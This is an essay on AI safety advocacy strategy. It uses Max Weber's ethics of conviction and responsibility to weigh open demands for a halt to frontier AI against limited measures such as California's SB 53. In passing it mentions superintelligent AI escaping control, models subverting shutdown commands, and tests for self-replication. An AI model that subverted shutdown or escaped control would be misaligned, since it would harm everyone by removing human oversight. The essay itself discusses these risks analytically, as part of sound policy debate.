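# Conviction and responsibility in the political strategy of AI safety advocates

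## Weber's two ethics and the politics of AI safety

AI safety advocates try to get governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them believe that systems much more capable than people could escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction. They disagree about how to act on that belief politically. Some openly demand a halt, temporary or permanent, to the development of more capable AI. Others pursue the laws, alliances and company practices they can get now. People with similar views of the danger take both sides, so better information about AI would probably not end the disagreement.

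A legislator might ask an advocate of a global pause to endorse a bill that would make AI companies publish their safety plans. The advocate wants all the leading countries and companies to agree to halt development, with checks on compliance. The bill is a limited measure that would reduce some risk but let development continue. If she endorses it, it may pass, and a published plan may lead someone to catch a fault in time. Her endorsement may also help the legislator tell voters that the problem is under control. If she refuses, her goal will be clear, but the bill may fail with nothing to replace it. She may also wonder whether she can endorse at all a law that lets companies continue doing something she thinks could kill everyone.

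The usual names for these two ways of thinking come from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber (1919), in *Politics as Vocation*, contrasted an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. People who follow the ethic of conviction act on a principle and do not treat bad results as their own responsibility. People who follow the ethic of responsibility act so that they can answer for the results they could foresee. (The 1946 English translation has "ethic of ultimate ends" where later writers have "ethic of conviction".)

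### The Munich lecture

Weber gave the lecture on 28 January 1919 in a small Munich theatre attached to a bookshop, at the invitation of the Bavarian branch of the Free Student Union. The German Empire and the Bavarian monarchy had just fallen (Tribe, 2018, *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*). The Spartacists, a communist group, had failed to take Berlin earlier that month. Workers, former soldiers and students in Munich were agitating for rule by councils, and Kurt Eisner, a left-wing socialist, headed the Bavarian government.

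Weber had not wanted to speak. He proposed the liberal politician Friedrich Naumann instead, but Naumann was ill. The student organiser then apparently let slip that some of his radical comrades wanted to ask Eisner, and Tribe thinks this may have changed Weber's mind. Weber regarded Eisner as a conviction politician "without any sense of the consequences of his actions", so when he drew his contrast he was taking sides against a living opponent. An assassin killed Eisner a month later, as History Today's *World Wide Weber* notes. Weber still testified that summer in favour of two men from Munich's short-lived council republic, Ernst Toller and Otto Neurath, at their trials for high treason, according to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *On Max Weber*.

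Most of the lecture concerns states, parties and officials. Weber turns to ethics late, when he asks what kind of person should be allowed to put a hand on "the wheel of history". He wants that person to have three qualities. The first is passion, meaning devotion to a cause, which he separates from "sterile excitation", the thrill he thought many intellectuals were getting out of the revolution. The second is a feeling of responsibility towards that cause. The third is a sense of proportion, the ability to take in realities calmly and keep a distance from things and people, including oneself. Vanity threatens all three, because a politician who needs to stand in the foreground starts to care about the impression he makes instead of what he brings about.

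Weber puts the conviction maxim in religious terms: "The Christian does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord". Under the responsibility maxim, by contrast, one must "give an account of the foreseeable results of one's action". He adds at once, in a sentence that people who quote him tend to forget, that conviction is not the same as irresponsibility, nor responsibility the same as "unprincipled opportunism".

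Weber's main example of the ethic of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist who hopes to bring down capitalism through strikes. Proving to this man that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class more oppressed will not make "the slightest impression upon him". If a well-meant act ends badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God. He feels responsible only for keeping alive "the flame of pure intentions", and his deeds have value as examples. A believer in the ethic of responsibility starts from "the average deficiencies of people" and does not feel entitled to shift the consequences of his own acts onto others.

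The pacifist example is less convincing. A pacifist who follows the gospel refuses to bear arms, whatever the consequences. Weber says a politician would have seen that only a peace without winners could discredit war, because every nation would then have asked what the fighting had been for. Instead, some of the victors profited, and Weber blamed this on behaviour that had made further German resistance impossible. He gave no argument for this claim, and it is doubtful because the German army was already losing by the autumn of 1918. Anyone who claims to act from responsibility relies on a forecast, and Weber's own forecast about the pacifists was coloured by his politics. AI safety advocates who invoke consequences have to make forecasts about legislators, rival governments and machines that nobody has built yet.

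Weber argues that good ends often require morally dubious or dangerous means, and that no ethics can establish when, or how far, the end justifies them. A follower of pure conviction should logically reject all such means. In practice, he observes, people who have been preaching love against violence suddenly call for one last violent deed that will end all violence. The responsible politician uses dubious means knowingly and remains answerable for them, a predicament the philosopher Michael Walzer later discussed as "dirty hands".

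### "Here I stand"

Weber then allows for refusing to compromise, although people often use the lecture as an argument for compromise. He says that nobody can prescribe to another person which of the two ethics to follow, or when. He reckons that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians he meets are "windbags" drunk on romantic sensations. But he finds it "immensely moving" when a mature person who feels responsibility for consequences "with heart and soul" reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other," the words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther when he refused to recant in 1521. Weber says that anyone who is not spiritually dead could reach that point some day.

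Weber concludes that the two ethics are "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements", and that only someone who unites them has the calling for politics. In the lecture's last paragraph he describes politics as "a strong and slow boring of hard boards", which fits patient lobbying well. Two sentences later he says that people would never have attained the possible if they had not repeatedly "reached out for the impossible", which an advocate of a global pause can fairly cite in reply.

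A few pages earlier Weber had called the same two ethics "irreconcilably opposed", and his readers have argued ever since about how to fit the passages together. de Villiers (2018), in *Revisiting Max Weber's Ethic of Responsibility*, sorts the main answers:

- Lothar Waas holds that Weber merely described two existing approaches and preferred neither.
- Peter Breiner thinks that Weber found conviction unsuitable for politics and favoured an ethic of consequences.
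- Nicholas Gane and Hans-Peter Müller treat the two ethics as two legs, both of which a politician needs.
- H. H. Bruun finds in the closing pages a "responsible ethic of conviction", which is close to a third position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces part of the confusion to Weber's wording. He seems to have used "ethic of responsibility" both for the plain weighing of consequences and for the combined ethic that was supposed to go beyond it. On this account, Weber wanted to combine the two ethics and looked for a character strong enough to hold them together, rather than a formula. *Max Weber and the Ethos of Politics beyond Calculation* (Satkunanandan, 2014) objects to the common picture of Weber's leader as a hard-headed calculator, and argues that such a leader gives calculation only a limited role. *Max Weber and the Moral Dimensions of Politics as a Vocation* (Brassard,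 2012) argues that the two ethics combine over a career rather than within a single act, with the politician acting mostly from responsibility and occasionally, when ultimate values are at stake, from conviction.

Waas's reading is hard to reconcile with the remark about windbags. Weber plainly distrusted conviction on its own. His last pages support the view that he wanted both conviction and responsibility, and Brassard's version of that view usefully describes what wanting both would look like in a working life. None of these readers can draw from Weber a rule for when to stop bargaining, because he declined to give one. The advocate considering the bill learns from him that she must count the consequences and that there may be a point at which she is right to refuse anyway, but she does not learn whether this bill has reached it.

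### What kind of halt, and who wants it

"Halt" can mean a global pause, a unilateral stop or a conditional pause. In a unilateral stop, one company, employee or country stops whether or not others follow. A conditional pause begins, or continues, only if a stated condition holds, such as a dangerous test result or a matching pause by competitors. People often attack one of these demands with arguments that apply only to another. After a call in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true of a unilateral moratorium, but a global pause would bind China too.

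One of Weber's examples fits this difference closely. In the gospel, Jesus tells a rich young man to give away everything he has, and the command holds whether or not anyone else obeys it. Weber says a politician will call this "socially senseless" unless everyone does it, and will therefore turn to taxation, to "compulsion and regulation for all". A global pause matches the politician's approach because it would apply to everyone. A unilateral stop looks more like obeying the gospel command, although someone might also defend it by its effects, for instance as an example that others would follow.

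*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Each state's choice depends largely on how costly it thinks a loss of control would be. Above one threshold of perceived cost, a state does best to pause if its rival also pauses, and above a separate threshold it does best to pause even if its rival races. Under some conditions, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. A conditional pause with good monitoring suits that situation. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", and it bases its optimism on evidence that governments and the public are coming to see the danger as greater.

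The advocates vary, and protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI are the most visible. Holly Elmore, interviewed in Foom's *The moral critic of the AI industry*, founded a non-profit to campaign for a complete temporary halt. These groups broke with the movement's habit of working mostly behind the scenes, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Protest has also brought trouble. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made, and both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

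Research institutes study the risks and how to govern them, and some, like the Center for AI Safety, also issue public appeals. Policy organisations deal with lawmakers directly and disagree over how bluntly to speak. Gabriel Alfour designed a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell politicians plainly about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that most AI think tanks care too much about respectability, and says the real problem is that most politicians have never heard the argument. Safety researchers at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, are in the most awkward position, because they produce some of the most important technical work on the danger while their employers add to it. The movement's leaders have recently moved towards politics. They named advocacy, policy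 and governance as the top priorities in a February 2026 survey cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The head of a think tank that does such work wrote the essay, and tells readers to discount its claims accordingly.

The public demand for a halt is only a few years old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed this statement, which did not call for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public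 support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which 64% of Americans took a similar view. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. In April Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and in June it proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause or slowdown, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. In December 2026 there was still no global pause.

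### Why the labels mislead

Sorting AI safety advocates by Weber's scheme, with the protesters under conviction and the lobbyists under responsibility, misclassifies many of them. Politicians have long used the same distinction to present their own policies as the product of responsibility and their opponents' as mere conviction. de Villiers gives the example of Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor.

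Much of the case for demanding a halt is about results. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants advocates to state the danger plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that cautious messaging is "useless at best" because it draws attention away from the real problems, and harmful at worst because listeners sense that something is off. He may be wrong about listeners, but a survey or an experiment could show that, and Weber's syndicalist would not have cared about such evidence. Alfour's complaint about think tanks is likewise a claim about cause and effect. Roussel and colleagues go further and defend a moratorium by appealing to states' self-interest, without invoking moral duty.

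Conversely, some people compromise on principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of partisan, close to Weber's ideal, who holds passionate convictions but still welcomes a deal because she believes that no political claim, including her own, is the whole truth. An advocate might back a weak bill in that spirit, because she thinks a minority has no right to hold out for everything it wants. Another might back every bill because doing something feels better than doing nothing, and never check what the last one changed. The second advocate acts like a moderate but is as indifferent to results as Weber's syndicalist.

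A better way to tell the two ethics apart is to ask what would change the person's mind. If good evidence showed that demanding a global pause had made every kind of AI regulation less likely, an advocate who then dropped the demand, or at least pressed it less, would have been acting from responsibility all along, however loudly she had protested. A lobbyist who kept endorsing safety-plan laws after good evidence that they had delayed stronger ones would not be. The advocate with the bill on her desk could refuse to endorse it because she expects it to reduce the pressure on Congress, or because she objects to endorsing it whatever its effects. The legislator gets the same answer either way, but only the first refusal depends on a forecast that someone could check.

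## The case for openly demanding a halt

People who demand a halt usually make a moral argument and a strategic one. The moral argument is that it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever rivals do. The strategic argument is that a clear public demand recruits supporters, moves the range of acceptable opinion and gives politicians a reason to act. Evidence about voters or legislators could refute the strategic argument but not the moral one.

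### Gambling with other people's lives

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation message that Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. Two months later, Ralston (2026) made the same complaint in *Stop!*, pleading with everyone building frontier AI: "Humanity's future is not yours to gamble with."

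A person may take large risks with her own life but not with a stranger's, unless the stranger agrees, and nobody has asked the public about superintelligence. Even a fairly low risk can be too high to impose. No regulator would approve a drug trial with a one-in-ten chance of killing every patient, even though trial patients volunteer. Many people in the field think the danger from superintelligence is at least that high. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

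Like Weber's gospel command, the moral argument for a halt applies whatever others do, so it holds even against the usual reply that somebody else will build the system anyway. A company may think that its own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's a 30% chance, and conclude that it ought to win the race. Under the moral argument, it still may not build the system, because it would be responsible for the 10% risk and the rival for the 30%. Ralston also argues from results, saying that there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff", but that is true only if the winner's system would be about as dangerous as the loser's.

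The argument applies most directly to people who build AI, though whether safety staff should leave their companies is a separate, hard question. Campaigners and legislators don't build AI, so an advocate needs one more premise to get from "they must not do this" to a political demand. The premise is that governments should forbid acts that endanger everyone's life, as they forbid private citizens to make nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute this, but it doesn't require her to reject a weaker law in the meantime.

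### Why a blunt demand might work

For about a decade, people who worried about AI mostly did research. The forum user robo (2024) mocked this in *robo's Shortform*, saying the field's answer to how to stop people building dangerous AIs had been "research how to build AIs". Instead, robo wanted a plan ready for when 40% of the public came to share the fear.

Holly Elmore had made a fuller case for public advocacy in 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought AI risk into ordinary conversation. Elmore argued that "pause" makes a good slogan because it is hard to misunderstand, whereas "align AI" needs explaining and "regulate AI" could mean several contradictory things. A demand to pause would also change the debate. Companies would have to prove that the next model is safe, instead of critics having to prove that it is dangerous, and licensing or monitoring would begin to look like the moderate option.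 Elmore also saw a risk that if Donald Trump took up the phrase "Pause AI", his opponents might start to treat faster development as their own side's position.

In mid-2026 PauseAI, a federation of national groups separate from Elmore's PauseAI US, published a more detailed account of how a movement changes policy, da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It starts with the example of a member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because her constituents write to her about other things, her government is courting the industry, and acting would put her ahead of her colleagues. If voters had been writing to her about AI for six months, the same briefing would give her something she could defend. Da Rui and Fournes say they met such a case at their Brussels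 conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that an international pause needs five things: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI works on the public mandate, political will and the capacity to act on sudden events, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes expect some shock to make a pause briefly possible, and they think only a movement that already exists could use that opportunity.

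Some advocates demand a pause for practical reasons. They call it "an instrument, not our end goal" and would support a better instrument if they found one, but they doubt that a movement can "rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Whatever their slogans, they are acting from responsibility if we judge them by what would change their minds.

PauseAI has done a lot on less than $600,000 since 2023. It has groups in more than 15 countries. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest up to then. A campaign around the AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. These figures measure effort, though, and da Rui and Fournes wrote their post to raise money, saying PauseAI's funds would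 run out in October.

Two results come closer to a change in policy. Sixty policymakers signed the UK chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. Google may have planned the early access anyway, and Benifei only made a suggestion. But early testing is a more limited measure than a pause, so the British case gives some support to the authors' claim that an organised constituency is "net positive for any serious safety policy, not just a pause".

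The claim is plausible for a legislator who only wants proof that voters care. It is less obvious that people who joined to stop AI would write to legislators in support of a disclosure rule, or forgive a politician who offered them one. Their worries also differ. In a comment on the post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. The federation tries to hold everyone to one message with a charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence that it can revoke.

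Alfour reports quick progress by a different route. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. This suggests that many of them had lacked information more than pressure from voters. However, backing a campaign commits a lawmaker to little, and Bricmont's answer in Brussels shows that agreement may not lead to action.

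### MIRI's campaign

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, spent years on technical research before it turned to campaigning. It wants an international halt, and its reasons imply that weaker measures would probably not be enough. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability and that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent it.

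Someone who accepts all this will see little point in making companies publish safety plans, because none of the plans would work. Publishing them is much more worthwhile to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% and that better testing could halve it. MIRI's refusal to accept anything less than a halt therefore depends heavily on its technical pessimism.

In November 2026 MIRI and the creative agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign urging people not to accept superintelligence, with plans for cinema screenings and outdoor adverts in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it", a short form of the moral argument. rcc doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it does not explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. It also does not define the term,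 which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. Other forum users were more positive. Caleb Biddulph thought that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea from *The Terminator*, and Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none. Nobody in the exchange had data on viewers. The strategic argument depends on the demand being clear, and if rcc is right, the advert's demand was unclear.

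### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Separately, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

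A system would count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is what MIRI fears. It would also count if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This definition is much wider than the usual meaning of the word, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers systems already on sale. Reason magazine made this complaint in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. It also reported that Casar was by then calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

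PauseAI asks for a global pause. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but it would begin the pause at home without waiting for China. The objection about giving China an advantage therefore applies to the bill. PauseAI lists looking like a unilateral, Western movement among the ways it could fail.

Even a bill that will not pass gives supporters something definite to ask their representatives about and critics a definition to challenge. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on milder AI rules. By early December it had not become law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who called an existential catastrophe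 the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

### Is too much regulation the smaller mistake?

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that sophisticated people are very concerned about over-regulation, but that its stakes are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating here". Grace adds that badly aimed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident. Someone who agrees with Grace can accept a definition of superintelligence that is too broad.

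Grace's comparison is a good argument about mistakes that only cause delay. Some people may die because of a delay, if AI would have brought new medicines sooner, but not everyone would. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, favours restraint in principle and says that some of its opponents are in effect planning to die in any scenario where survival requires it. But Carlsmith also warns that an international regime could concentrate power, yield ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Grace's comparison does not cover these risks, because they involve more than unintended slowness.

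### Impossible, or too early

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, rejects this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an American slowdown alone will probably not be enough. The group proposes that America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume development as slowly as competition with China allowed.

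Campaigners for a halt say that the belief that a halt is impossible is part of the problem. Da Rui and Fournes call this belief self-fulfilling, because few people try to stop a race that they think nobody can stop. Grace's earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, contrasted the field's ambition in building AI with how quickly it gave up on slowing AI down.

Advocates of a halt are right that political will can change, but some of the difficulty of halting is technical. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, more can be done with any chips outside government control. Governments that distrust each other would also have to agree on who approves the next step, ideally without sharing secrets. A halt of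 a year or two therefore looks much more feasible than one of decades.

Even people who want a global pause disagree about whether a company should stop alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, objects to unilateral stops that would give up the safety work still possible if no global pause comes. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company resumes training if nobody follows.

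In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) thinks the danger is too far off to justify a halt now, with no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Decker wants the leading companies to keep their lead so that they have time to delay when a risky situation comes up. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the views in it.) But three years is not long in politics. Campaigners have been asking for a pause since March 2023 and still do not have one. Elmore also argued in 2023 that nobody knows where the last safe stopping point is, and that a halt just short of superintelligence would be precarious because whoever broke it might reach superintelligence straight away. A conditional pause would partly address Decker's objection, since governments could prepare it now and use it only when the evidence called for it, an approach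 Carlsmith calls "building the brakes".

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume in a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to "pacing", which means speeding development up or slowing it down according to how well institutions are coping, but admits that no one yet knows what this would involve in practice. As a demand to organise a movement around, pacing has the same vagueness that Elmore saw in "regulate AI".

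### Political capital

Legislators will put only limited effort into AI, and they may stop taking an advocate's calls about smaller requests if she asks for a ban. Halt campaigners answer that organising voters creates support as well as using it up. Years of quieter lobbying had not achieved much either, since Congress had done little to restrain the industry by September 2026. Grace also thinks that colleagues exaggerate the danger of involving the public, treating the public as a wild god that someone might wake.

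The better-founded worry is that Republicans could come to see a halt as a left-wing cause. PauseAI wants a movement that people across the political spectrum can join, but two leading progressives wrote the ban bill. Elmore's bad dream about Trump involves the same problem with the parties reversed.

### A pause that never ends

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post from 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that a pause might work too well. wolajacy says AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and by rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum. If development stops, wolajacy argues, investors will be scared off and the money will be hard to bring back, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", with only Moore's law still driving progress. wolajacy fears that superintelligence would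 then never arrive, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Grace had responded about three weeks earlier, in the post on over-regulation, to the fear that AI, once stopped, might never be restarted. Grace compared refusing to stop AI for that reason to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. Grace also wrote that "forever is a long time" and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

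wolajacy's own premises help Grace. If Moore's law continues through the winter, the computing power for a given model keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a much smaller investor could start again. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times.

Regulators may be harder to win back than investors. Between the creation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 and 2023, no American reactor went from first application to operation, although nobody had forgotten about nuclear power. Americans could see what they were missing because other countries kept building reactors. Under a global pause, no country would offer that comparison, and an agency that is blamed for disasters, but not for the absence of cures that nobody has invented, would have little reason to grant approval. Grace's reply does not address this problem. Negotiators could make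 the treaty expire unless its members renewed it, but then every member would know the date by which to prepare for a race.

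## The case for winning limited measures first

Any lasting pause would need officials who can test a model, check what its developer reports and order a stop. Few governments have them. Advocates of limited measures think a government gets such officials by passing modest laws and then having to carry them out. If advocates refuse these laws while they wait for a treaty, they may get one that nobody can enforce.

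They also expect benefits that do not depend on a later pause. An engineer with legal protection may report a fault she would otherwise have kept to herself. Once companies have a duty to report accidents, legislators can shorten the deadline with a brief amendment, which is much easier than creating the duty. Officials who have passed one bill with an advocate's help are more likely to listen when she asks for more.

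Another argument for starting with limited measures is that legislators do not yet know which rules will work. They may entrench bad rules if they act early, or be too late if they wait. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency laws ease this dilemma. Companies disclose how they manage risk, officials check the claims, and later laws can rest on better evidence. Such laws can also win support from people who oppose a halt. The American Enterprise Institute, which objected to a moratorium on superintelligence, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

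### The conditional pause of 2023

In 2023, months after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, some safety researchers argued for a conditional pause instead. Regulators would require standard tests of each new model, such as a test of whether it could copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to stop making it more capable until the developer could show that the danger would not arise.

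A later pause would let researchers study more powerful models before it began. The evidence of danger should be clearer by then, so governments might be willing to pause for longer. Agreement would also be easier, since no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. Supporters of a later pause conceded that a flat pause was simpler to explain and harder to cheat.

Some of them also thought stirring up public pressure would be a mistake. They expected companies under pressure to switch to safety work that looked good, and they worried that a loud controversy would stop governments from doing things they might otherwise have done quietly. Private persuasion seemed to be working. One sign was SB 294, an outline bill on AI safety that the Californian state senator Scott Wiener put forward that year.

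Critics replied that governments take years to negotiate a treaty, so if they wait for an alarming test result, they will start too late. A company might also cross the agreed line without consequence, and some campaigners thought companies had already done so.

A conditional pause needs mandatory tests, prompt reports, and an authority with the power to act on them. All of these are limited measures. SB 1047, which grew out of Wiener's outline, would have supplied some of them.

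### SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to models that performed about as well. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the first version, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. A developer that could not make this determination faced further duties.

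Wiener narrowed the bill several times. By the summer it covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its requirements "not onerous". OpenAI, Anthropic, the state Chamber of Commerce and members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, still objected that it focused too much on catastrophes and could hurt small open-source developers. Wiener replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and reduced the attorney general's powers, according to an August 2024 news report on techyes.

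The bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom would still have placed heavy demands on developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they would have had to set up safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing, and 30% for later violations.

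Eight Californian members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He vetoed it in late September. The law firm Linklaters reported that he agreed with Wiener about the need for safety protocols but wanted regulation based on empirical evidence. In his veto message, Newsom also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Campaigners for a halt say something similar about limited measures.

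The veto of SB 1047 is awkward for both sides. Its supporters asked for too much to get a law in 2024. But the bill would not have imposed a halt, and Wiener had been making concessions for months. Opponents still called the bill's supporters "doomers" and their fears science fiction, so moderation had not earned them much credibility.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, along the lines the group had recommended (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). AI companies had already promised to test their models and write safety protocols. Wiener's office said the bill would turn those promises into law and "establish a level playing field".

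Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, according to the California Legislature. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, so it knew what it was giving up by backing a narrower bill. But the veto of SB 1047 had left California with no law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Once a company's promise becomes law, the company also cannot easily drop it when a competitor drops a similar promise.

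The compulsory audits, the shutdown capability and the duties before training were all dropped. Companies got 15 days instead of three to report an incident, and the maximum fine became $1 million per violation. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine of that size would have little effect on them.

SB 53 lost more on its way through the legislature. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that it gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions of who and what the law covers, which could have made the law easier to tighten later. Under the final text, the Department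 of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to adopt.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The law requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but largely leaves the quality of that management to them.

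### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The bill required annual audits and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the talks reached a stalemate, and she treated this text as her best offer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says she reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. In her official memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the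 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

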